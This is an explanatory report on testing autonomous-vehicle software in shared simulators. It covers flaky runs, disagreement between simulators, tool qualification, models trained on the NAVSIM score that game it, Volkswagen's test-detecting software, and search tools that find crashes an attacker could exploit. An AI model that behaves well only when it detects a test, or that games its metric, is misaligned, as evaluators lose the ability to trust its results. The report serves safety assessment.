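If the shuttle hits the visitor in one run out of ten, a single run will pass 90% of the time, and ten runs will all pass about 35% of the time. The company would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the crash at least once. If it repeated each of its 10,000 nightly scenarios just ten times, its annual computing bill would rise from $137,000 to $1.37 million. It could run 1,000 scenarios ten times each for the original price.

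A quicker way to start is to check a sample. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which takes 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test was flaky, so they could repeat only the doubtful tests. For Pylot, this cut the number of simulations from 10,000 to 3,631, although the search found slightly less severe results. But training the classifiers required running 1,000 tests ten times each, so a company would save money only if it kept using the same set-up for a long time.

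Many companies run tests automatically after each software change and block the release if one fails. *SensoDat* (2024), a paper on a dataset of simulated driving, warns that flaky tests hold up releases in this way without necessarily revealing a fault in the software. Engineers who have seen a dozen failures vanish on a second run will also be tempted to simply rerun the next failed test, even though that failure may be real.

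### Whether two simulators agree

A simulator can give the same wrong answer every time. One way to catch this is to run the test in a second simulator.

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Abdessalem and colleagues (2021) ran the same scenarios in two industry-grade simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a vision system that detects pedestrians. They got inconsistent results both for safety violations and for how the vehicles and pedestrians behaved, so the problem isn't limited to free software. They recommend that developers plan to test in more than one simulator and choose measures that depend less on a simulator's internal workings. For example, the distance between a bumper and a pedestrian is easier to compare across simulators than one program's own "collision" signal.

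*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a framework called digital siblings, which runs a separate search for failures in each of two simulators and produces a map of the test cases from each. The tester then has more confidence in the cases where the two simulators agree. *Simulator Ensembles* applies the same idea by searching for failures that several simulators share.

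Requiring simulators to agree has a drawback. Suppose each of two simulators misses 10% of real failures and reports a false failure in 10% of safe scenarios, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Real failures missed | Safe scenarios failed |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 10% | 10% |
| Count a failure only if both report it | 19% | 1% |
| Count a failure if either reports it | 1% | 19% |

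Counting a failure only when both simulators report it almost doubles the number of missed failures. That makes it the wrong rule for safety evidence, even though it would appeal to a developer with too many failures to review. A better approach is to have an engineer examine every case where the simulators disagree.

Different simulators may share errors. AirSim and older versions of CARLA both run on Unreal Engine 4, so a company that switched between them could encounter the same engine fault in both. Even when two simulators give the same result, it may not match what happens on the road. SensoDat notes that drone tests have behaved differently in simulation and in the real world, as well as between simulations.

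The shuttle company could check this by repeating 20 of its simulated tests on a track with a dummy pedestrian. These should include some tests that the shuttle passed in simulation as well as ones it failed, because repeating only the failures could show that the simulator was too pessimistic but would never reveal a crash that it missed.

### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose five developers each use their own validation tool, and each tool has a one in ten chance of missing a particular hazard. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the developers share one such tool and rely on it completely, the chance is one in ten.

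The real figure lies somewhere between, because separate tools are never fully independent. People who build simulators read the same papers and find the same things hard to model. Suppose 90% of hazards are easy, and each tool misses only 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, like low sun shining through a wet windscreen, and each tool misses 82% of them. The average miss rate is still 10%. But the chance that all five tools miss a hazard is now

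0.9 × 0.02⁵ + 0.1 × 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.037

or about one in 27, even though nobody shares any code.

Developers who share a tool don't make all the same mistakes, because they choose different scenarios, write different safety requirements and run different track tests. For example, the shared tool might cause half of each developer's misses, while the other half are independent of other developers' misses.

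| Assumption | Chance that all five miss the hazard |
|---|---|
| Separate tools, independent misses | 1 in 100,000 |
| Separate tools, same hazards hard for all | 1 in 27 |
| Common tool, causes half the misses | 1 in 20 |
| Common tool, causes all the misses | 1 in 10 |

The 82% is invented, and a lower percentage would make separate tools look better. But the table shows how much the one-in-100,000 figure depends on assuming independence.

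The same mistake is easy to make within a single vehicle. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99% of the time and processes 20 images per second. If a crash requires the detector to miss an obstacle in all 20 images from one second, and each miss is independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. But those images are nearly identical, so if the detector misses a visitor in a dark coat in one, it will probably miss her in the next.

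Developers seem to concentrate on a few tools. *Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS AD Testing* (2023) counted 181 driving simulators in the research literature, but earlier surveys named CARLA, AirSim and the traffic simulator SUMO as the most popular.

### Whether more users find more bugs

A common and strong argument for shared tools is that more people look for their faults and a single repair helps everyone. Sharing a tool makes it less likely that another developer will catch a hazard that one developer misses and warn the rest, but it doesn't in itself change how often each developer misses hazards. If wide use cut the common tool's miss rate from one in ten to one in twenty, each developer's passengers would be safer than with separate tools, even though all five developers would still miss the same hazards.

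Few driving simulators have more users than CARLA. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that users had made more than 3,000 copies of it on GitHub, and that it could still behave differently when given the same input twice. This fault affects nearly every test, and it remained despite the thousands of people interested in the tool.

However, users had found the fault, and the problem with the collision checker was also known by the time Osikowicz and colleagues wrote about it. CARLA's developers now claim better repeatability, especially for traffic, and supply a few quick tests for it. The delay came after the faults were found. Most published studies that use CARLA don't mention flaky results, which Osikowicz and colleagues attribute to researchers not knowing about the problem. A repair also helps only the people who install it, and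 the CARLA Leaderboard code that Tehrani and colleagues worked around was several versions behind.

Whether users report a bug also depends on what kind it is. If a simulator crashes on start-up, many users will notice within hours and several will report it. But almost nobody notices simulated brakes that are 10% too strong, because the drive looks normal and more tests pass. To find that fault, someone has to compare the simulator with measurements from a real vehicle. The complaint about CARLA's steering in the Autoware discussion included no such measurements.

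Flakiness makes good bug reports harder to write. A programmer often shrinks a failing test by removing one piece at a time and checking whether it still fails, a technique called delta debugging. If the failure disappears after the programmer removes a parked van, the van may be part of the cause, or the simulation may have run differently that time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adapts the technique to flaky tests and tries it on two cyber-physical systems, one of them a small mobile robot.

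The best example in favour of openness is the work by Olleja and colleagues, who checked open code for the UN's model drivers against real near-crashes. Those three people did more to expose the models' errors than thousands of users without such data would have. A shared tool benefits from many users mainly if some of them have real data to compare it with and are free to publish what they find. The confidentiality clause in NVIDIA's dataset licence, for example, could discourage users from publishing such findings.

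### What the rules require of tool users

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, covers software tools. For each use of a tool, a developer must assess whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product or let one through, and how likely somebody would be to notice the tool's wrong output.

For a simulator that supplies safety evidence, the answer to the first question is yes. The second answer then determines the tool confidence level:

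- TCL1, if the developer would very probably catch the error some other way
- TCL2, if the chance of catching it is moderate
- TCL3, if it is lower than that or unknown.

Despite its name, TCL3 requires the most work. At TCL1, the developer doesn't have to qualify the tool. At the other levels, the developer can rely on past use, assess how the tool's makers developed it, validate the tool directly, or use a tool whose makers followed a safety standard. For the most dangerous functions, the standard favours the last two options.

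A tool's confidence level depends on how it is used. The shuttle company's simulator might be TCL1 if the company repeats every important simulated test on a track, but it could be TCL3 if the company relies on the simulator alone to test rare crashes. An open project therefore cannot set the level for all its users by publishing a certificate.

A free tool's popularity doesn't satisfy the standard's requirements for an argument from past use. The developer needs evidence that people used the tool for the same purpose in comparable conditions, with a systematic record of its malfunctions. The argument covers only the version they used, so a company that upgrades CARLA to get a repaired collision checker has to start building that record again.

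The EU regulation has broader requirements for simulation. Its credibility assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the operational design domain and the system in question. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also set credibility criteria. ISO 26262 mostly deals with tool malfunctions, while a credibility assessment also covers a tool that works as intended but models real conditions, such as a wet campus road, poorly.

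Under all of these rules, the vehicle's developer must produce the evidence. A commercial supplier can make this easier by selling a qualification kit, with test cases and documents for certain uses, but the customer must still show that its own use matches those uses. A free tool usually comes with no such kit, and software under the MIT licence comes "as is", without warranty. The shuttle company would have to record which version it uses, test it for repeatability, compare its simulated brakes and cameras with the real ones, and keep a list of known faults.

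Some validation work is the same for every user, so several small companies could validate one version of CARLA together and publish the results, including failed tests. Each company would then add the checks specific to its own vehicle and roads. A mistake in the shared results would mislead all of them, so at least one company should repeat part of the work without looking at those results.

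## When developers tune to a published test

Developers who can read a test will work on their product until it passes, which is often why someone publishes a test. In 2003, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars for American buyers, introduced a side-impact crash test. Only about one model in five earned a good rating at first. Almost all now do, and that progress has saved lives, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*.

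A later test had more mixed effects. In 2012, IIHS began crashing cars into a barrier that overlapped a quarter of the car's width on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, in some cases mainly on that side. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the damage reached 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side.

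The published test made drivers safer, but some manufacturers tuned their cars only for the driver's side, the side it rated. A buyer would have been wrong to take the rating as proof that the car protected everyone inside. IIHS later rated the passenger's side too, and virtually every vehicle it tests now earns a good rating on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*.

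A company that develops driving software may likewise use published merging scenarios to make its car better at merging in general, or only in those scenarios. Its customers may take either result as proof that the car is safe.

### A metric that prefers leaving the road

Tuning does more harm when the metric is wrong. Early tests of driving models often used average displacement error, the average distance between the path a model plans and the path a human driver took in a recording. There is usually more than one safe way to drive, so a safe path can score badly on this metric.

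KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example of two plans for a situation in which the human driver drove at 100 km/h. One plan stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h. The other stays at 100 km/h but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road.

| Plan | Average displacement error (lower is better) | Simplified NAVSIM score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 70 km/h | 18.75 m | 0.70 |
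| Swerve off the road | 0.90 m | 0.00 |

Leaving the road looks about 20 times better than slowing down when measured by displacement. The slower car falls another 8.33 metres behind the recording every second. If the test compares positions every half second for four seconds, the gap grows from 4.2 to 33.3 metres and averages 18.75. The swerving car is never more than 1.8 metres from the recorded path.

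A model can even achieve low displacement errors without camera images. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) note in *NAVSIM* that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, an older dataset, involve simple straight driving. One model, given only data on how its own car had been moving, matched the best displacement errors of its time.

### Four simulated seconds

NAVSIM replaces the comparison with a short simulation. The model receives sensor data from one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds, with no chance to change the plan. A simulated controller steers a simple model of the car along the planned path, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

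NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
- EP is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC is 0 if the time to collision ever falls below a threshold, and 1 otherwise.
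- C is 1 if the car accelerates and brakes smoothly enough for comfort.

Because the formula multiplies by DAC, a car that leaves the road scores zero however well it does otherwise. If the car that slows to 70 km/h makes 70% of the possible progress and gets full marks for everything else, it scores (3.5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.875. KE:SAI gives 0.70 because it uses a simplified version of the score.

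Dauner and colleagues also removed the easiest scenes. A car that holds its speed and direction scores 79% on the full dataset and 22% on the filtered scenes. A model without cameras scores about 66% on the final test, compared with 84% for the best camera-based models they tried and 95% for the human drivers.

The score also agrees fairly well with closed-loop tests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the rankings of eight models on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, the set of CARLA tests with reactive traffic. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Displacement error had no significant relationship with closed-loop results. But eight models are a small sample, and the model that ranked third on NAVSIM ranked fifth on Bench2Drive.

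NAVSIM can't show how a small mistake grows, because the model plans only once. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore classes the original version as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics. That version also doesn't account for red lights, stop signs or most collisions from behind. KE:SAI adds that a model can score well even if it needs more memory than a typical car's computer has or takes too long to plan.

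*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second version. Before the test, the organisers render camera views from positions, headings and speeds that differ from the recorded drive. The model has to plan from these views too, and those closest to where its own driving would probably have taken it count most. *SimWAM* (2026), a paper on a driving model, gives the new formula:

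NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

DDC penalises driving in the wrong direction and TLC running a red light. LK measures lane keeping, and HC and EC measure comfort.

### Zero failures in a thousand scenarios

A good metric can still give false assurance if the developer has already seen the test cases. Suppose a developer's software fails in 5% of the situations it will meet, and someone publishes a representative sample of 1,000 of them. The software fails about 50. The engineers write a patch for each failure, such as "brake earlier when there is a white van 31 metres ahead, next to a bus stop". After about 50 patches, the software passes every published scenario.

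Patches this narrow rarely apply to other scenarios, so the software would still fail about 50 of 1,000 new ones. If the engineers had instead found a common cause, such as poor detection of people half hidden by vans, the failure rate on new scenarios might have halved. Either way, the software would have no failures on the published test. A team can get the same result without cheating if it keeps adding failed scenarios to a model's training data until the model passes.

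If a system tuned to the published test still has a true failure rate of 5%, running it on just 59 new scenarios gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 fresh scenarios at random, and the software passes them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly the same limit.

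A limit of 0.3% may not be good enough. If each scenario represents one trip and a shuttle makes 100 trips a day, it could fail about every three days without contradicting the test result.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that the scenarios came from. Suppose none of the scenarios included rain, but it rains on 2% of real trips and the shuttle fails on a quarter of those. Rain alone then causes failures on 0.5% of all trips.

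Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. Software with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 fresh scenarios. If the developer tries 20 times, with new scenarios each time, the chance of at least one perfect result is 64%. An assessor who hears only about the best attempt will be misled.

### Models trained on the score

Developers now use NAVSIM's score to train models as well as to test them. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined how this affects driving, starting with behaviour that the original score ignores. They shifted planned paths sideways into an oncoming lane without changing the speed. In 42 matched pairs, the wrong-way car travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the lane's direction, but the mean score differed by only about 0.00002.

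They then compared released models before and after reinforcement learning that used the NAVSIM score, or something close to it, as a reward. The score of one model, ReCogDrive-2B, rose from 0.863 to 0.905. But its lane-keeping result fell from 0.860 to 0.802, it drove in the wrong direction slightly more often, and its planned paths changed direction more than three times as much. The score hardly reflects these changes in direction because the simulated controller smooths many of them out before NAVSIM measures the drive.

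Zhu and colleagues also ran the models in a closed loop on 288 difficult scenes, where each model could replan every half second. They moved the car in two ways. In one, a controller and a vehicle model followed the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator put the car exactly at its planned position. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | NAVSIM | Closed loop, controller | Closed loop, playback |
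|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

With playback, three of the four models did worse after training. Qwen-Drive left the road 111 times, up from 26. Training helped when the simulated car used a controller, and those results are probably more realistic because a real car also has one. But a company's real vehicle may follow plans differently from the simulated one. NoRD improved under both conditions and on most of the researchers' other measures, so training on a score can produce real improvement, though NoRD also started with the lowest score and had the most room to improve.

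Good NAVSIM results are also weak evidence that a model can turn a corner. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on 269 turns from three photorealistic closed-loop simulators. Four released models produced successful plans for 86% to 95% of the turns in NAVSIM but passed only 9% to 68% of the closed-loop turns, where the rules were more lenient. The car often failed by running off the road, and most failed turns involved no collision with another vehicle.

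In the same study, five models did better, on average, on the benchmark their developers had trained them on or reported results for. They passed 64% of the turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two. Some of these models had never trained on scenes from that benchmark, but their developers may have used its score to choose which version to release. Differences in cameras and roads could also explain part of the gap.

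Gao and colleagues then retrained 5% of the parameters of openpilot's lane-keeping model, partly in AlpaSim. Its pass rate for turns rose from 19% to 76% in AlpaSim, and from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47% on the other two benchmarks, where they did no training. More than three quarters of the gain carried over, which is good evidence that the model had learned to turn and not just to pass AlpaSim's tests.

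CARLA's tests have a related weakness, because developers typically train and test their models on the same kinds of scenario. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of routes, and the two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic. One route in each pair has a familiar CARLA scenario, and the other has a change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes.

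The most striking failure involved a wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The stronger models were near-perfect on the familiar routes but failed completely on this one. One of them had lidar, which can detect a wall whatever is printed on it. To check that the changed routes were solvable, the researchers extended a rule-based driver to handle them and gave it the simulator's own data. The rule-based driver succeeded on 95% of the changed routes.

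### Cars that recognised their test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a regulated product that performed well only during its test. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. Volkswagen installed software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

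The EPA's first notice, on 18 September 2015, covered cars from model years 2009 to 2015, so the deception had lasted for years. A week later, the agency told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to find such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

Driving software could recognise a simulator from its images or maps. This could happen without the developer intending it, because a model trained heavily in one simulator may drive well only when the world looks like that simulator.

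Manufacturers can also exploit a test without breaking the law. The International Council on Clean Transportation, ICCT (2013), found that manufacturers appeared to be using the tolerances permitted in Europe's old laboratory test for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide to get unrealistically low results, though it did not accuse anyone of illegal behaviour. The gap between official and real-world emissions grew from 8% in 2001 to 38% in 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT: From Laboratory to Road*. The test that replaced the old one in 2017 gave results closer to real driving, but the gap then grew by 80% in five years, Clean Energy Wire (2024) reported.

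### Held-out scenes in the AlpaSim challenge

Developers can't patch individual cases in a held-out test because they never see those cases. The first NAVSIM contest, in 2024, used private driving data. The 143 teams received the sensor recordings but not the labels that the organisers used to score their plans. After the contest, the organisers reopened the leaderboard with a public set of test scenes.

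The AlpaSim challenge of 2026 combines private scenes with closed-loop simulation. KE:SAI, NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab run it in two tracks, one based on NVIDIA's driving dataset and one on nuPlan. It works like this:

1. A team develops its driving model with public data and checks it on public validation scenes.
2. The team puts the model in a container, a package that includes the software it needs to run, and submits it.
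3. The organisers run it on their own computers, in thousands of private scenes from ten countries. It must fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every tenth of a second.
4. The leaderboard shows a score for driving ability and a safety metric.

Each team gets three official submissions a month, according to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026). The organisers review registrations to prevent extra attempts through duplicate accounts. With three attempts instead of 20, the software with a 0.3% failure rate would have about a 14% chance of a perfect result.

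In late October 2026, the standings were still provisional. The organisers planned to give at least the top three teams in each track extra runs, to reduce the effect of random variation. They aimed to choose the winners of the NVIDIA track by 15 November and those of the nuPlan track by 23 November. Teams can't measure how much they have tuned to the public scenes by subtracting their official score from their local one, because the two scores use different scales.

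The organisers of a held-out test have to be competent as well as honest. In the nuPlan track, the check for leaving the road was at first switched off by mistake. Another fault caused cars to fail for leaving a permitted corridor when they hadn't. On 22 October, NVIDIA announced that the organisers had fixed this second fault and re-scored the existing entries. The old standings remained available for comparison. Teams could examine the scoring because the simulator's code is public, but a mistake in a private scene would be much harder for them to spot.

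The organisers also need to be neutral. KE:SAI and NVIDIA both develop driving models, though entries from the hosts can't win prizes. When participants complained about the timing of a new baseline model for the nuPlan track, the organisers extended that track's deadline by about two weeks.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to fix, because a team can't see the scene in which its car crashed. Gerstenecker and colleagues instead published all of Fail2Drive's scenarios and prohibited training on them. This costs less and lets anyone study a failure, but it relies on developers to follow the rule, which they could break by accident if the scenarios end up in a larger training dataset.

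The hospital shuttle company could run its own small held-out test. One engineer who doesn't work on the driving software could lock away a fifth of the campus recordings and turn them into tests for major releases. The programmers could study the failures after each test, but those scenes would no longer count as unseen.

### Random variants and counter-metrics

Organisers could also publish the program that generates the scenarios but choose the numbers on the day of the test. For the motorway cut-in, they could publish a range of gaps and sideways speeds, then draw 1,000 combinations. Developers would know which skill was being tested but could not tune their systems to the exact cases.

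Gao and colleagues show why variants help. On one benchmark, they ran every turn from eight slightly different starts, for example moving the car half a metre or changing its heading by 3 degrees. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns. Testing from a single published start would have been misleading on many of those turns.

If each scenario had eight starts, the shuttle company could fit only 1,250 scenarios into its 10,000 nightly runs. It would also have to remove combinations that no vehicle could survive, or the test would produce the false rejections that Li and colleagues warn about. Developers can still tune to the generator. If it produces only cut-ins, the test won't show what the car does when it meets a wall with a road painted on it.

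In Mobility Engineering, Musa and Khawaja propose exposing gaming by publishing counter-metrics, such as robustness checks and results under changed conditions, next to the main score. Zhu and colleagues effectively did this when they measured lane keeping and wobbling in models trained on NAVSIM's score. Counter-metrics often take little extra work because they can use simulations the developer has already run.

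Someone still has to decide what to do when the main score rises and a counter-metric falls. Combining the two in one formula can hide the conflict again. When Zhu and colleagues rescored ReCogDrive-2B's plans with NAVSIM's newer formula, the total still rose from 0.834 to 0.854, even though the formula includes lane keeping, which had worsened. The gain disappeared on the harder two-stage test. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the separate measurements with the total, and rechecking the whole scoring process whenever its rules change.

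### Cheap tests and thin evidence

Musa and Khawaja expect shared safety tools to remove a large upfront cost for start-ups and encourage responsible innovation. The same saving could also help a careless company. A company that had to write its own simulator needed capable engineers before it could show a customer any results. With a free simulator and 1,000 published scenarios, a weak team could produce an impressive pass rate much sooner.

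Whether this makes people less safe depends on what would have happened without the free tests. If the company would have launched its shuttle without any simulation, the tests are an improvement because they may reveal some faults. If the hospital would have refused a shuttle with no test results but accepts one with a perfect score on public scenarios, the tests expose patients to risk earlier.

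A stricter customer or regulator can reduce that risk by asking for a safety case. Suppose the company reports zero failures in 1,000 scenarios. An assessor would need to know:

- whether the developers had seen the scenarios, and how many times they had tried
- how the scenarios compare with real trips on the campus
- which version of the software passed, and what has changed since
- how closely the simulated brakes and cameras match the real ones
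- what the shuttle does if a sensor fails or it starts to snow
- what the company will monitor after launch, and what would make it stop the service.

The company could answer only the second half of the first question from a test log. Answering the rest requires measurements, design documents and judgement. Li and colleagues conclude that testing can't yet provide strong enough guarantees of an autopilot's essential properties, partly because so many autopilots behave inconsistently from one test to the next.

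The company can also strengthen its case by starting service at 10 km/h, with an attendant who can press a stop button. With its gentle brakes, the shuttle needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 km/h once it starts braking, and about 1.3 metres from 10 km/h. The lower speed and the attendant would probably protect patients better than another thousand passes on published scenarios.

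## Whether released tools help attackers or military users

A program that finds ways a shuttle can crash could also help someone who wants to crash it. In *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (2025), partly funded by the US Department of Transportation, Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues describe a possible attack on cars in which one person finds a driving manoeuvre that makes a particular driving system crash, and people around the world use it against other vehicles with the same system. As far as Celik and colleagues know, developers don't test for deliberate physical interference.

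Deliberate interference also undermines the probabilities in a safety case, because they hold only if disturbances arise as the model predicts, and an attacker can choose when to cause one. In the earlier toy example, a cyclist swerves across the shuttle's path at the worst moment on 1 trip in a million. If the shuttle makes 100 trips a day, that happens about once every 27 years. A hostile cyclist who knew about the failure could try to cause it on any trip.

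### What an attacker would need

Besides a search tool, an attacker would need:

- a copy of the target's software, or a good model of how it behaves
- a simulator that matches the real vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings
- a way to reproduce the conditions physically, at the right moment.

In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Song, Ozmen and colleagues searched for ways one car could make another crash. They assumed the attacker knows the victim's driving software, can measure the victim's speed and position from a nearby car, and has a simulator that runs the software. Their search used robustness, the same measure that guides S-TaLiRo and Breach.

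They also required the attacking car to obey traffic signals, drive in the correct lane and avoid crashing. Ordinary failure searches have no such requirement, and some of the failures they find would be of little use to an attacker. For example, an attacker who copied the pedestrians in Corso and colleagues' study who moved towards a stopped car would get hit.

In 14 simulated driving scenes, Song and colleagues found 219 successful attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware, which they grouped into 28 types. In about 73% of the attacks, the victim's car hit another vehicle, a person or a fixed object.

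Both systems are open source, which makes the first requirement easy to meet and the second much easier. An attacker can download the software and crash it in simulation thousands of times in private. With a closed system, the attacker would usually have to experiment on real vehicles, where each attempt is slow, dangerous and visible, or build an imitation that may not fail in the same ways. But keeping the source code secret isn't enough to prevent private testing. Lee and colleagues found failures in ACAS X using only compiled prototypes, so anyone who obtained a running copy of closed driving software might be able to search it for failures too.

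A matching drone simulator, Project AirSim, is also public. According to IAMAI Simulations, it works with PX4, a popular open-source autopilot, whether PX4 runs as a program or on a real flight controller.

A failure is most likely to carry over between vehicles that share code. A company that builds its shuttle on Autoware inherits Autoware's faults, except where it changes the code. Unrelated systems with similar designs can also share a weakness. In one of Song and colleagues' attacks, openpilot crashed partly because it uses only a short history of camera images, and another system that uses an equally short history might do the same. However, different brakes or cameras could prevent the crash, so the attacker would have to test again.

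Setting up driving software with a simulator and testing tools takes expertise. Celik and colleagues connected Autoware and CARLA to two existing testing tools: Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes, and VerifAI, a testing toolkit. The tools advance in fixed steps, but Autoware runs in real time, and the team couldn't speed Autoware up. Connecting openpilot to CARLA required a custom bridge because neither project officially supports the combination. The team then packaged the openpilot set-up to run on other machines. A package like this saves work for anyone who receives it, whether they want to fix openpilot or attack it.

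The crashes Song and colleagues report all happened in simulation, which is weak evidence about what would happen on a road. Celik and colleagues leave closed-track tests with human drivers to future work. Song and colleagues also describe one real incident, in which a Tesla on Autopilot steered off the road as another vehicle passed and the Tesla's driver had to intervene. They don't consider the other vehicle's behaviour malicious. The simplest interference, such as Celik and colleagues' example of putting a traffic cone on a vehicle's bonnet, doesn't need a search algorithm.

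### Faults in open driving and drone software

Researchers have used failure searches to find many faults in open software. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reports 34 bugs: 18 in Autoware, 13 in a driving program called Behavior Agent and three in the CARLA simulator. The researchers reported all of them to the developers, who had confirmed eight of the Autoware bugs and acknowledged two of the CARLA ones by the time of publication.

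*ConTest*, a paper on a search tool for drones and similar vehicles, reports 253 cases in which PX4 or ArduPilot, another popular open-source autopilot, failed to check its inputs properly. Only 58 of these were new, and developers acknowledged 54.

Developers sometimes fix faults quickly. For *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), researchers scanned source code without running it and reported two weaknesses to Autoware and four to Apollo. Autoware's developers fixed both within a month. But a fix doesn't always work. In *From Control Model to Program*, researchers investigating drone accidents found that four recently patched ArduPilot bugs could still cause trouble, and alerted the project.

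These totals can't be compared directly, because a bug may be anything from a misread number to a crash. The studies also differ in how long developers had to respond before publication.

Language models can now do much of the search for flaws. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system of three software agents that examines PX4 and ArduPilot. The first reads selected parts of the source code and suggests possible logic flaws. The second writes a test for each one and runs it in a simulator. The third checks the flight log for the predicted fault.

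| Stage | Suspected flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| First agent's suggestions | 428 |
| After removing those that need special hardware to check | 193 |
| After simulator tests and log analysis | 147 |
| After review by two experts | 107 |
| After merging duplicates | 105 |

The experts rejected 40 (27%) of the 147 flaws the system reported. An attacker or small developer who lacked the experts' knowledge would waste time on these false leads. In a small preliminary trial, a language model found a known flaw in all three attempts when the researchers gave it a carefully chosen extract of the code, but none of the four models they tried found it in the complete files.

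In 57 of the 105 cases, the autopilot mishandled a command, for example by accepting an impossible value. In another eight, a safeguard failed, such as the virtual fence that keeps a drone out of restricted areas. To exploit a flaw in how a drone handles commands, an outsider would first have to get the drone to accept a command. This can be done. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes real-world tests in which researchers compromised drones in flight, in some cases by injecting messages.

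Many of these flaws are dangerous even without an attacker. In one, PX4 switches to hold mode when the operator pauses a mission, but the drone keeps flying towards its next waypoint. If the operator paused the mission to avoid an obstacle, the drone could still hit it while the display showed that the drone was holding.

Liang and colleagues have released their tool and the full list of flaws. It is unclear how many of the 105 flaws the developers have fixed.

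### Arguments for release and for delay

The pause fault is a good argument for releasing search tools. It puts operators at risk whether or not attackers exist, and developers can't fix a fault they haven't found. Developers also gain more from a search than attackers do, because they know what the software is supposed to do, can read its internal logs and can change the code. Regular checks can find many defects; monthly scans of ArduPilot's code found 889 over four years, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*.

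Research on attacks can also help defenders. Song and colleagues turned US safety standards into seven requirements that a program can check and other testing tools can use. They also grouped similar attacks so that developers could look for each group's cause.

Keeping a tool secret also gives less protection once papers describe how it works. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, explains what some fuzzing tools alter and what feedback guides them. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for failures. A capable programmer could build a basic version of such a tool from the survey and the original papers. Withholding the code would still slow that programmer down, since Liang and colleagues' system has more than 16,000 lines.

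The main argument for delay is that a developer has to fix every serious failure, while an attacker needs only one that works. If someone publishes a new way to make the hospital shuttle crash, the company may not be able to respond quickly, because its engineers already have more failed runs than they have time to review.

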